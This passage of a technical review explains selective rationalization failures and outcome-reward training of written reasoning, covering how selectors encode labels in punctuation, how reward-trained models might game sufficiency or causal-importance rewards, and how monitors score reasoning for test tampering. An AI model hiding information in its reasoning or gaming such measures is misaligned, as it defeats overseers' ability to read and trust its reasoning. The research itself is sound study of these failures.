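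*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that degeneration and meaningless rationales persist even when both networks start from pretrained language models. A pretrained selector understands the review better, which helps it find the right phrase but also helps it work out the label that a code would transmit.

### How a poor choice becomes permanent

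A code is useful only if both networks use it, and Liu and colleagues describe how one can start by accident. Early in training, the selector keeps words more or less at random, and it may keep a hyphen from several negative reviews. The predictor learns to associate hyphens with negative reviews, which lowers the error whenever the selector keeps a hyphen from another negative review. In one of their examples, a trained system kept only "-" from a negative review that mentioned "stale cereal grains", and classified it correctly.

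Yu and colleagues call this process *interlocking*. In their example, a text has two sentences and the selector must keep one. Sentence A predicts the label better, but the selector starts out keeping sentence B, and the predictor adapts to B. The table gives example losses for each combination.

| | Predictor fitted to A | Predictor fitted to B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector keeps B | 20 | 2 |

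Both networks would do best with A. But once they have adapted to each other on B, the loss rises from 2 to 10 if only the selector switches to A, and to 20 if only the predictor does, so both stay with B.

Gradual change doesn't necessarily help. Let the selector keep A with probability π, and let the predictor be whichever of the two in the table does better. The loss is then

$$\min\big(20-19\pi,\;\;2+8\pi\big)$$

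It rises from 2 at π = 0 to about 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1 at π = 1. Gradient descent from any point below π = 2/3 ends at B.

Yu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a linear function of the selection probabilities. If we instead use the best predictor for each set of probabilities, the loss is the minimum of many linear functions, so it is *concave* (it can bend only downwards). This means that one predictor serving a mixture of selections can do no better than separate predictors specialized for each. A concave loss can have local minima at its corners, where the selector always makes the same choice. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the selector will get stuck at one. A flexible predictor that could handle both sentences equally well would flatten the hump in the loss, provided that the selector still kept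 A often enough for the predictor to learn from it.

Interlocking and degeneration are different failures. In interlocking, a selector that always keeps sentence B transmits nothing through its choice, so its rationale is a weak reason but contains no code. The training objective favours sentence A, but training cannot reach it. In degeneration, as with the comma code, the objective itself favours the wrong answer. Interlocking can still make a code permanent. Once the predictor has adapted to commas and periods, a phrase about ruby colour produces a large error, so training does not push the selector towards it.

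To test interlocking, Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on only the first sentence of each beer review before starting joint training. The system had to explain ratings for aroma or palate, but first sentences usually describe appearance, and fewer than 1 per cent of the test reviews had the relevant passage there. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, and all figures are percentages.

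| Rating explained | Passes over the data before joint training | Label accuracy | Rationale F1 | First sentence selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 14.5 |
| Aroma | 15 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 31.2 |
| Aroma | 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5 |
| Palate | 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 63.9 |
| Palate | 15 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 83.1 |
| Palate | 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 |

Without this bad start, the same method reached an F1 of 65.9 for aroma and 51.0 for palate, with label accuracy of about 84 per cent. With it, rationales for palate became almost worthless, while label accuracy fell by only about eight points. Interlocking may not be the only cause in the most extreme case, because a version based on soft attention, which should in theory avoid interlocking, also failed there. Yu and colleagues suspect that the overtrained predictor's gradients had become too small to correct it.

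A misleading clue in the data had a similar effect. Yu and colleagues added a comma or a period to the start of each review so that it matched the label 70, 75 or 80 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, the aroma system had a label accuracy of 84.7 per cent and an F1 of 63.4. At 80 per cent, accuracy was only slightly lower, at 83.3 per cent, but F1 had fallen to 3.4 and the system nearly always selected the first sentence.

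*Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning* (2024) notes that the problem can also start with the selector. Liu and colleagues pretrained a selector to keep the first word of positive reviews and drop it from negative ones, then trained it jointly with a new predictor. When this position code initially matched the label 63 per cent of the time, the final system had an F1 of 43.9 on palate. When it initially matched 76 per cent of the time, F1 was only 8.8, although label accuracy was 87.6 per cent. A more reliable initial code left less room for improving predictions by finding the relevant words.

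These experiments create the bad start on purpose, so they don't show how often one arises naturally. Yu and colleagues found that, in ordinary training on aroma or palate, the original method selected sentences about the beer's overall quality in more than 20 per cent of reviews during the first seven passes over the data. They found no severe case for appearance. Liu and colleagues add that the predictor usually learns faster than the selector, which gives it time to adapt to poor selections. They got the best rationales when they set the predictor's learning rate to about a fifth of the selector's.

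### Correlations that selection creates

The added punctuation was a misleading clue in the data. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, show that selection can create such a clue even when the data contain none. They call a pattern *trivial* if it is independent of the label in the original data, as commas are when they appear equally often in positive and negative reviews. The predictor, however, learns from pairs of selected words and labels, which depend on the selector g. With equally common labels, the probability that a review is positive, given that the selector kept pattern t, is

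$$P(Y{=}1\mid Z{=}t,\,g)=\frac{P(Z{=}t\mid Y{=}1,\,g)}{P(Z{=}t\mid Y{=}1,\,g)+P(Z{=}t\mid Y{=}0,\,g)}$$

Suppose half of all reviews are positive, every review contains a comma, and an untrained selector happens to keep only a comma from 30 per cent of positive reviews and 20 per cent of negative ones. A review reduced to a comma is then positive with probability 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. Once the predictor learns this, keeping only a comma reduces the loss on positive reviews and increases it on negative ones. The next updates might therefore shift the rates to 40 and 10 per cent, raising that probability to 80 per cent. This is encoding under the formal definition given earlier, because the presence of a comma in a review gives no information about the label, but its selection does.

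Liu and colleagues also give a causal explanation. The selector's parameters depend on both the patterns it selected earlier and the labels of those reviews. Two independent causes generally become correlated when their common effect is held fixed, and the selector's parameters are already fixed whenever it makes a selection. Patterns and labels can therefore become correlated even if they were originally independent.

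Liu and colleagues removed the accuracy objective from the selector, so it picked about 10 per cent of each review more or less at random. A predictor trained on these fragments classified about 95 per cent of the training reviews correctly. A different predictor, trained on full reviews, classified only about 58 per cent correctly from the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned to rely on trivial patterns.

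The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorized fragments instead of learning a code. A fragment of some 14 words is often unique among about 30,000 training reviews. The 58 per cent may also underestimate the sentiment in the fragments, because a predictor trained on full reviews has no practice with fragments. The experiment therefore shows that a predictor can fit labels to almost any selection. This is enough for interlocking, which needs only a low training error on poor rationales, but it doesn't establish that the selector's choices encoded the label.

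Liu and colleagues base their other, more direct test on a proof that if a trivial pattern occurs with both labels, a suitable selector can make it indicate either label with any probability strictly between 0 and 1. A selector that kept commas only from negative reviews would reverse the code in the example above. Real evidence is harder to reverse, because no selector can associate a phrase with negative reviews if the phrase never occurs in them. They therefore trained a second selector, the *attacker*, to pick words from each review that would make the existing predictor give the wrong label.

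The attacker often succeeded against the original method on all three kinds of beer rating. Some of these successes may not involve trivial patterns, because many reviews mix praise and criticism. An attacker can pick a real complaint from a positive review, and a good predictor should classify that complaint as negative. But when Liu and colleagues also trained the predictor to treat the attacker's selections as uninformative, F1 rose by 0.9 to 9 points in all nine comparisons with the original method on beer reviews. If the attacker had mostly been finding real evidence, this training should have made the rationales worse. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

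## Training the selector and the predictor apart

A code works only if the selector transmits the label and the predictor has learned to decode it. Some methods therefore keep the predictor's errors from training the selector, while others keep the selector's choices from training the predictor. A third group allows both kinds of training but penalizes codes.

### Rationales from a finished model

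*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) separated the two networks completely. Its method, FRESH, trains its models one after another, and no error signal passes from a later model to an earlier one.

A *support model* first learns to predict the label from the full text. A scoring method then rates each word's importance to that model, using either the model's attention weights or the gradient of its output with respect to the word. A simple rule turns the ratings into a rationale, for example by keeping the top-rated 20 per cent of words or the unbroken passage with the highest total rating. Finally, a new classifier learns to predict the label from the rationales alone. Its errors change only its own parameters, so nothing rewards the selection for being easy to decode. Training the models in sequence also removes the need to sample masks,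 because each model can train with an ordinary backward pass.

The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for the predicted labels, so it measures the quality of the decisions and not of the rationales. All the models used BERT, a pretrained language model.

| Task | Words kept | Full text | Original method | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 90 | 74 | 81 |
| News topics | 20% | 94 | 92 | 91 |
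| Results of medical trials | 10% | 73 | 53 | 68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 68 | 64 | 67 |

Separate training improved the decision on four of the five tasks, although it had reduced accuracy on the bird photographs. Joint training was also unreliable. On single sentences, the original method scored from 47 to 84 depending on the random seed, while the best version of FRESH stayed between 80 and 82. The comparison somewhat favours FRESH, because the table compares the best of its four variants with the best of the original method's two. The original method also tended to keep all of a text or none of it, so Jain and colleagues forced its rationales to a fixed length before classifying them. Its predictor may have been trained on few rationales of that length.

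People also classified 100 film reviews from the rationales alone. They were right 92 per cent of the time with unbroken passages from FRESH, 88 per cent with those from the original method and 84 per cent with random passages of the same length. On the questions about a passage, the corresponding figures were 69, 57 and 65 per cent. The rationales were therefore usable, but not much more informative to people than random passages.

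FRESH removes the incentive for a code, but one can still arise because the importance ratings come from a model that has processed the whole text and predicts the label. If that model's attention happened to focus on commas in reviews it classified as positive, the new classifier could learn the pattern, because it trains on those selections. Sequentially trained concept models have the same weakness.

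*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) tested FRESH with several scoring methods and found that the classifier's performance depended on which one supplied the ratings. With one method, DeepLift, the classifier scored 97.1 on Yelp reviews, compared with 96.9 for a model that received the full text. Good rationales could explain the high score, but so could selections that reveal the support model's answer.

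### A predictor trained on random selections

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, started from the other end. Their method, REAL-X, still uses the label error to train the selector, but it never trains the predictor on the selector's choices. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples with their labels.
2. For each example, toss a fair coin for every input feature (a word or a pixel) and blank out the features that come up tails.
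3. Update the predictor so that it gives the correct label a higher probability, based on the features that remain.
4. Let the selector choose features from the same examples, and update it according to how well the current predictor does with them. The predictor does not change in this step.

If r is the random mask, s the selector's mask and λ the penalty for each feature kept, the predictor q and the selector maximize different quantities:

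$$\text{predictor: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x_r)\big]\qquad\qquad \text{selector: }\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid x_s)-\lambda\,|s|\big]$$

Finishing the predictor before training the selector works about as well.

The coin tosses are independent of the label, so which features are visible carries no information about it. In the earlier example where every review contains a comma, random masks leave only a comma equally often in positive and negative reviews. An ideal predictor that sees only a comma therefore gives the review a 50 per cent chance of being positive, and a selector gains nothing by keeping only the comma in positive reviews.

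The same training should reveal omitted switches. In the earlier example with three coins, a jointly trained predictor learns that the displayed coin is always the relevant one, so the selector can leave out the switch coin. When the selector displays only the relevant coin, a predictor trained on random masks gives the matching label a probability of only 0.7. Its average loss is then about 0.64 bits, which falls to 0.47 if the selector also displays the switch. The selector therefore does better by including the switch as long as the penalty for one more feature is below 0.17 bits.

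Jethani and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eleven features, one of which controlled which of the others affected the label. REAL-X displayed this feature in every case on all three datasets, while three jointly trained methods displayed it in 24 to 62 per cent of cases. REAL-X's drawbacks were small. Up to 11 per cent of the features it displayed were irrelevant, and its label accuracy was at most about a percentage point below that of the best joint method.

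A predictor trained on random masks can also check explanations from other systems. The researchers call this test EVAL-X and applied it to handwritten digits, where a model given the whole image was right 97.8 per cent of the time. L2X and INVASE are earlier joint methods, and BASE-X is a joint version of REAL-X that serves as a control.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
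|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel selected | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X identified ten digits from a single pixel by using the pixel's position as a code for the digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favours such codes. If the input determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and training penalises the number of features selected, the best solution selects at most one.

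EVAL-X is not a neutral test of REAL-X, because REAL-X trained its selector against the same kind of predictor. EVAL-X also has to extrapolate when it sees only one pixel, since its training masks kept or hid each pixel by coin toss, leaving about 392 of an image's 784 pixels visible and almost never just one. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because no single pixel could identify a handwritten digit 96 per cent of the time. REAL-X lost seven points when EVAL-X replaced its own predictor, although both had learned from random masks. Its selector had probably adapted to some quirks of the predictor it trained with.

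Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest x-rays by whether each showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and BASE-X came next with 2.29. The rankings measure plausibility, but they give some reassurance that the selections had not become arbitrary.

Random masks do not stop a selector from choosing evidence to suit an answer it has already reached. Suppose a review praises a beer's lacing and complains about its head. The selector can infer from the whole review that the rating is positive, then pass on only the praise. The predictor uses the praise in its ordinary meaning, without any secret code. But the selection still reveals more about the rating than the words themselves do, so it counts as encoding under the formal definition, and the reader never learns why the complaint counted for less.

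### Blocking one path between the networks

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a partial separation called A2R. It adds a second predictor, which receives the whole text with each part weighted by attention. The selector produces these weights, and the parts with the largest weights also become the rationale that the ordinary predictor receives. If L_att and L_rat are the label errors of the two predictors and D measures how far their predictions differ, the losses are

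$$\text{selector and attention predictor: }\;L_{\text{att}}+\lambda D\qquad\qquad\text{rationale predictor: }\;L_{\text{rat}}+\lambda D$$

The rationale predictor's gradient does not reach the selector. After training, only the rationale predictor remains in use, so words outside the rationale still cannot affect its prediction.

The attention predictor is meant to prevent interlocking. In the earlier two-sentence example, a predictor that receives only sentence B cannot learn that sentence A is better, but an attention predictor receives some of both and can learn from both. Under certain assumptions its loss is convex (it bends only upwards), so training cannot get stuck at B. Attention alone would be a poor guide, because the lowest loss usually comes from giving weight to both sentences, and the worse one may get more. The term D counters this by favouring weights for which the rationale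 alone leads to the same prediction.

The separation is incomplete. D depends on the rationale predictor's output, so that output still influences the selector. In the experiments, the two predictors also shared all their parameters except the output layers.

A2R helped most where the original method had failed badly. When added punctuation matched the label 80 per cent of the time, rationale F1 rose from 3.4 to 53.2 for aroma and from 0.6 to 43.5 for palate. In ordinary training, F1 rose by 4 points for aroma and 7 for palate, with no loss of label accuracy. It did not change for appearance, where the researchers had seen no severe interlocking. But when Liu and colleagues rebuilt A2R to select individual words instead of whole sentences, its F1 on palate was 57.4, against 65.5 for the original method, so the benefit depends on more than blocking the gradient.

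A simpler method, DR, only gives the two networks different learning rates. Liu and colleagues list it among the existing remedies in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. It fits the earlier finding that a slower predictor leads to better rationales. Learning rates change how training proceeds but not the loss, so a perfect comma code would be as good a solution as before. They also take work to tune, particularly in systems with more than two networks.

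### Making codes costly

Other researchers kept joint training and added an opponent. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu and colleagues train a third network, the *complement predictor*, to predict the label from the words that the selector dropped. The selector pays a penalty if those words are nearly as informative as the ones it kept:

$$\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{kept}}-L_{\text{dropped}}+h\big)$$

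Here the two losses are the errors of the ordinary and complement predictors, and h is the margin by which the second should exceed the first. Suppose h is 0.2 and the ordinary predictor's error is 0.3. A comma code leaves all the real evidence in the dropped words, so the complement predictor, which reads those words, might also have an error of 0.3, and the penalty is 0.2. If the selector keeps the real evidence instead, the complement predictor's error might rise to 0.6, and the penalty falls to zero.

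This largely fixed the selector that received a predicted label, the version most prone to codes. With 10 per cent of the words kept, the precision of its rationales rose from 68.4 to 85.7 per cent, while label accuracy fell only from 87.1 to 86.2 per cent. On the texts that discussed only appearance, a classifier's accuracy on the dropped words fell from 85.8 to 73.6 per cent. People who read only the dropped words guessed the rating correctly 58 per cent of the time, compared with 63.5 per cent under the original method.

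The original selector had less of a problem and benefited less. Its precision hardly changed, but its recall at 20 per cent of words rose from 80.0 to 85.2 per cent. In the later comparison with A2R, complement control was within a point of the original method on aroma and palate, but more than four points worse on appearance.

The penalty also depends only on what the selector leaves out. A selector could avoid the penalty by keeping the phrase about the ruby colour, and still add a comma or a period for the ordinary predictor to decode. The rationale would contain the right evidence, but the decision might not depend on it.

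Chang and colleagues' method, CAR, is designed to counter the code itself. It looks for words that support a given class, such as "positive". One selector takes words from positive reviews and another from negative ones. A *discriminator* is trained to identify which kind of review a selection came from, while both selectors are trained to make it classify their selections as positive.

Suppose that positive and negative reviews are equally common and that "refreshing" appears in 30 per cent of positive reviews and 5 per cent of negative ones. If both selectors keep the word whenever they can, a selection containing it comes from a positive review with probability 0.30/0.35, or 86 per cent. A comma appears in every review, so the selector for negative reviews can keep it as often as the other selector does. The probability is then 50 per cent, and the comma doesn't help to distinguish the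 two kinds of review. The selector for positive reviews therefore does best by choosing words that the other selector cannot keep as often, because negative reviews rarely contain them.

The proof assumes that a text is an unordered collection of independent words, so it doesn't cover codes based on position. In experiments that kept about 10 per cent of the words, CAR had the best rationales for five of the six aspects of beers and hotels being rated. On the sixth, beer aroma, its F1 was only 40.1, compared with 57.3 for the original method. Chang and colleagues suggest that many of the passages people had marked for aroma contained both praise and criticism, while CAR selects only one at a time. To reach 10 per cent, it sometimes selected words about other aspects of the beer. CAR also produces a rationale for each class, whichever is correct, so its rationale for "positive" does not show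 why the positive evidence outweighed the negative.

### When more sharing helps

In *FR*, Liu and colleagues found that sharing more between the selector and the predictor helped, so separation is not always the remedy. Their method, Folded Rationalization, gives both networks the same *encoder*, the part of a network that turns words into internal representations. The encoder first processes the full review, and a small output layer marks the words to keep. The same encoder then processes only the kept words, and another small layer predicts the label. The predictor still receives no dropped words, because the networks share parameters but not information about the particular review.

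The table shows rationale F1 after the deliberately bad start described earlier, in which the predictor first trained on the opening sentence of each review.

| Rating explained | Passes before joint training | Original method | A2R | Folded Rationalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma | 10 | 61.5 | 69.2 | 72.8 |
| Aroma | 20 | 11.0 | 46.3 | 70.6 |
| Palate | 10 | 5.5 | 45.5 | 57.7 |
| Palate | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.9 |

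Folded Rationalization also recovered when the selector started with a position code. When that code matched the label about 76 per cent of the time, its F1 was 51.0, against 8.8 for the original method. In ordinary training, F1 rose from 72.3 to 82.8 for appearance and from 58.1 to 73.4 for aroma, but only from 65.5 to 67.0 for palate.

Sharing helps because it limits how far the predictor can adapt to the selector. In the original design, a predictor that receives only hyphens can specialize entirely in hyphens. A shared encoder also has to process every full review well enough to choose words from it, so it cannot specialize as easily. The two networks also learn at a similar speed, so the predictor cannot settle on a poor selection before the selector has improved. REAL-X obtains a similar effect by training its predictor on random selections. In both cases, the predictor or its encoder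 learns from text that the selector did not choose. FRESH removes more of the connections between selector and predictor, but its final classifier learns only from chosen text.

Liu and colleagues offer a proof that an ideal Folded Rationalization model gives the same prediction for any two rationales made up only of uninformative words. A comma and a period would then be interchangeable, so they couldn't serve as a code. But the proof assumes that training has already reached a solution as accurate as the full text allows. Liu and colleagues also argue that if adding an uninformative word leaves the selection unchanged, the encoder's representations must be unchanged too. That doesn't follow, because the output layer reduces each representation to a keep-or-drop decision, and many different representations lead to the same decision. The proof gives a reason why sharing an encoder might help,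 but no guarantee.

Later results are also more mixed. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu and colleagues compared Folded Rationalization with the original method on three beer ratings and three rationale lengths. Folded Rationalization had the higher F1 in seven of the nine cases, by 0.5 to 20 points, but scored 7 points lower on palate when 20 per cent of the words were kept. Adding the attacker described earlier, which looks for selections that mislead the predictor, raised Folded Rationalization's F1 in all nine cases. Sharing an encoder therefore probably hadn't removed all reliance on trivial patterns.

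### What separation leaves open

FRESH guarantees that its final classifier used only the words in the rationale, but it doesn't guarantee this for the support model that supplied the importance ratings. Jain and colleagues state that the ratings need not be faithful to that model, and attention weights in particular may not reflect which words it used. Suppose a bank's existing model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's address, but its attention weights are highest on the applicant's income. A FRESH classifier trained on the income passage may also reject the application. The passage would accurately show what that classifier received but misrepresent why the first model rejected the application. Jain and colleagues also acknowledge that FRESH does not readily show why it selected a particular rationale or how the classifier used it.

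Zheng and colleagues pointed out that the same gap exists in the joint methods. They also argue from experiments that several of the remedies cannot guarantee that degeneration won't occur. Liu and colleagues agree, and attribute the failures to correlations that the selector creates.

Work with pretrained language models supports the critics. Most remedies for joint training were developed with small recurrent networks, which process text word by word. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* reports that when BERT replaced these networks, rationale F1 on aroma fell from 41.8 to 32.0 for the original method and from 50.2 to 39.5 for Folded Rationalization. Size alone does not explain the drop, because a recurrent network with three layers did better than one with a single layer.

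The researchers attribute the drop to BERT's internal representations. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every word, and by the last layer the words' representations are much more alike. This makes it hard to train a selector to separate relevant words from commas, while the predictor is powerful enough to fit the labels anyway. In nearly half of the test reviews, the original method with BERT predicted the right label from a rationale that largely missed the relevant passage and contained at least 30 per cent punctuation and function words such as "the". That threshold is low, since function words are common in any English text. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the share of reviews was 12 per cent.

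Their own method, PLMR, divides a single pretrained model in two. In a 12-layer BERT, the first seven layers select the words by dropping irrelevant ones in stages, before the representations become too similar. The remaining layers predict the label. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text, so it again receives words the selector did not choose. The table gives rationale F1 with BERT when each method keeps 10 per cent of the words. People marked about 18 per cent of the words as relevant to appearance, so even a perfect selection could score only about 71 on that aspect.

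| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| A2R | 34.3 | 41.2 | 34.6 |
| Folded Rationalization | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Blocking a gradient and sharing an encoder gave similar, modest improvements, and the large advantage of Folded Rationalization over A2R disappeared. Most of PLMR's gain came from where and how it selects words, since PLMR still scored 55.0, 59.5 and 47.1 without the extra training on full text. The original method predicted the appearance rating correctly 91.5 per cent of the time with its poor rationales, so label accuracy did not show that the rationales were poor.

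PLMR may not guarantee that its predictor's decision depends only on the rationale. The paper describes the predictor's input as the selected words, but when PLMR processes the full text, it gives the predictor the internal representations from the earlier layers. If it does the same for rationales, the representation of each kept word already contains information from the dropped ones.

The comparison did not include FRESH or REAL-X. FRESH used BERT throughout and predicted labels well, but Jain and colleagues did not measure how much its rationales overlapped with the words people had marked. Full separation may therefore avoid the trouble that pretrained models cause in joint training, but these experiments do not test this.

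## What rewarding only the answer does to written reasoning

Written reasoning starts as ordinary language the model learned in pretraining, so a private code is less likely to form than in the other two systems. The text can still drift, and DeepSeek-AI needed an extra reward to keep R1's reasoning in one language.

A model can use the question as well as its written reasoning to produce the answer, so training puts less pressure on the reasoning to carry hidden information than it puts on concept scores or selected words. If the model can find the answer without writing anything, neither hiding information in the reasoning nor reasoning well increases its reward.

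### When reasoning makes no difference to the reward

The policy gradient gives every token of the reasoning the same multiplier as the answer that follows. Write R(c) for the average reward when a model writes the reasoning c and then samples an answer. Averaged over many samples, the part of the update that acts on the reasoning is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x)\big]=\sum_c \big(R(c)-b\big)\,\nabla\pi(c\mid x)$$

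Suppose a model is equally likely to work through a puzzle step by step or just restate it. Its answer is right 90 per cent of the time when it works through the puzzle and 30 per cent when it restates it. The baseline, which is the average success rate, is then 0.6, so training encourages working through the puzzle with a weight of 0.3 and discourages restating it with the same weight.

Now suppose the model gets better at answering directly, until it is right 90 per cent of the time either way. R(c) is then the same for every c. The probabilities of all possible texts add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and the whole sum is zero. An individual update still raises the probability of every token that preceded a right answer, but over many samples the increases and decreases cancel.

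When a model can answer equally well without its written reasoning, rewarding only the answer neither preserves the reasoning nor removes it. The text can still change for other reasons, such as sampling noise, or training on the answer changing parameters that also produce the reasoning. Whether outcome training keeps reasoning useful therefore depends on how well the model can do the task without it.

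### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, followed two properties of written reasoning through outcome training. *Causal importance* is the average change in the probability of the model's answer when the reasoning is cut short. The researchers cut the reasoning after each token in turn and make the model answer at once. If the original answer has probability p_k after the first k tokens and p_T after all T of them, then

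$$\text{causal importance}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the original answer and anything else. In bits, the divergence is 0 when the original answer has the same probability in both distributions, and 1 when its probability is 0 in one and 1 in the other.

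If one decisive step raises the probability of the answer from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is about 0.53 at every cut before that step and zero at every cut after it. The score is about 0.53 if the model takes the step at the end, 0.27 if it takes it halfway through, and 0.05 if it takes it a tenth of the way through and spends the rest of the text checking the result. A low score can therefore mean that the model settled on the answer before it began reasoning, or that it did so early in the reasoning and kept writing.

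*Sufficiency* measures whether a verifier reaches the same answer from the reasoning with and without the question. The verifier, another model (GPT-4o mini), reads the reasoning with the answer deleted and predicts the answer once with the question and once without it. The score is 1 if the predictions agree and 0 if they differ. Reasoning that consists of "rotate the matrix, then keep the last two columns" would probably score 0, because the verifier needs the question to know which matrix to rotate.

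The two measures correspond roughly to the failures described earlier. A causal importance of zero means the decision does not depend on the explanation. Low sufficiency can be a sign that the explanation contains hidden information, since a verifier could not decode a private notation. An explanation written in such a notation would therefore tend to have high causal importance and low sufficiency.

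Sufficiency is both too lenient and too strict as a test of whether people can follow the reasoning. It is too lenient because a text can lead to the right answer while omitting necessary steps, as the researchers acknowledge. It is too strict because a person checking a model's work normally has the question too. Someone who has the matrix can get the answer by following the two instructions above, but they would be redoing the work rather than checking the model's version of it.

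### Results on forty tasks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length before answering. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained it on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of more than 100 puzzles and exercises that programs can grade. They chose tasks on which the model already had some success but could still improve.

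| | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it fell during training | 19 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
| Correlation between starting and final values | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between its change and the gain in accuracy | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The correlations are between rankings of the tasks, and all but the 0.17 are statistically significant. Outcome training improved accuracy but did not consistently raise or lower either measure. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

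In an advanced geometry task, the trained model wrote out slopes, line equations and the point where the lines crossed, and both measures rose. In a task requiring a series of operations on a matrix, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate matrices, and both measures fell.

Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. Sufficiency fell on 63 per cent of the tasks with smaller gains. This fits the calculation above. A model can often make a moderate gain by learning to guess well from the question, but if it has no quick way to the answer, it can make a very large gain only by reasoning better.

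To test that explanation, the researchers trained a second set of models on the same tasks with the same settings, but made them answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were about five points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This comparison does not rely on cutting the reasoning short, so it supports the view that low causal importance on these tasks meant the reasoning was unnecessary, and not just that the decisive step came early.

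The starting values also mattered. Training can improve the model's reasoning if its first attempts affect its answers, because good and bad reasoning then receive different rewards. Otherwise, the reward provides little signal for improving the reasoning. Interlocking in rationale extraction also depends on the starting point, but there a poor selection persists because the predictor has adapted to it, whereas here the model can answer directly without using its reasoning.

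These figures come from a small model and a set of tasks that includes many puzzles outside mathematics. The count of 19 also does not distinguish a slight decline from a collapse. The experiment shows that outcome rewards do not guarantee reasoning that matters to the answer, but it does not show how often reasoning stops mattering in larger models on harder tasks.

### A few worked examples before the reward

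Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues tried two remedies. They tested one on eight tasks where both measures had ended close to zero, including mini sudoku, counting the ones in a binary number and rotating a matrix. They asked a stronger model, o3-mini, to explain its solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to reproduce these explanations word by word, without training it on the final answers, and then gave it ordinary outcome training.

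| Worked examples | Final causal importance | Final sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without worked examples and reached roughly 0.5 to 0.63 with the larger sets of examples. On the matrix task, the model now listed the matrix after each operation instead of describing a plan.

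The worked examples have some of the effect of concept labels because they give the explanation its own target. But concept labels apply throughout joint training, whereas the examples only set the starting point. Both measures rose during the outcome training that followed, although the same reward had lowered them when training began without examples. The reward therefore has no fixed effect on reasoning, but strengthens whatever kind of reasoning already helps the model answer.

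The examples also taught the model how to solve the puzzles. Some of the higher accuracy, and perhaps some of the higher causal importance, may come from that knowledge rather than from a general habit of using written steps. This approach also requires a stronger model to write the examples.

### Rewarding the two measures

The other remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the two measures to the reward for the answer:

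$$r=r_{\text{answer}}+\alpha\cdot\text{sufficiency}\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=r_{\text{answer}}+\beta\cdot\text{causal importance}$$

To save computation, the researchers calculated causal importance by cutting each text only at every tenth of its length. Reward weights of 1 worked best. Each added reward generally raised both measures, and accuracy stayed close to the level reached with the answer reward alone. The added reward gives no information about how to solve a task, so it did not reliably help where the model started with almost no right answers.

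A model rewarded on a measure can learn to raise its score without improving what the measure was meant to capture. For example, it could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its reasoning. The researchers therefore also scored the texts after removing paraphrases of the question as well as the answer. Sufficiency still rose under this stricter test.

A model could exploit a reward for causal importance differently, by learning to answer badly whenever its reasoning is cut short. The reasoning would then look essential even if the model could have answered without it. The researchers found that the rewarded texts contained more task-specific intermediate steps, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Both additions also reward properties of the text itself, so they give up the separation that a pure outcome reward provides.

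### What a monitor can learn from the reasoning

People who oversee a model often need a narrower kind of information than its complete grounds for an answer. They may want to know only whether it copied an answer from a hint or tampered with a test. *Monitorability* is how well a reader of the reasoning can tell such facts, and the reader is usually another language model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), a study from OpenAI, scores it by multiplying two rates:

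$$\text{score}=\text{true positive rate}\times\text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of cases without it that the monitor does not flag. The score is the product of the two, so if both are 80 per cent, it is 0.64. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half the cases at random scores 0.25.

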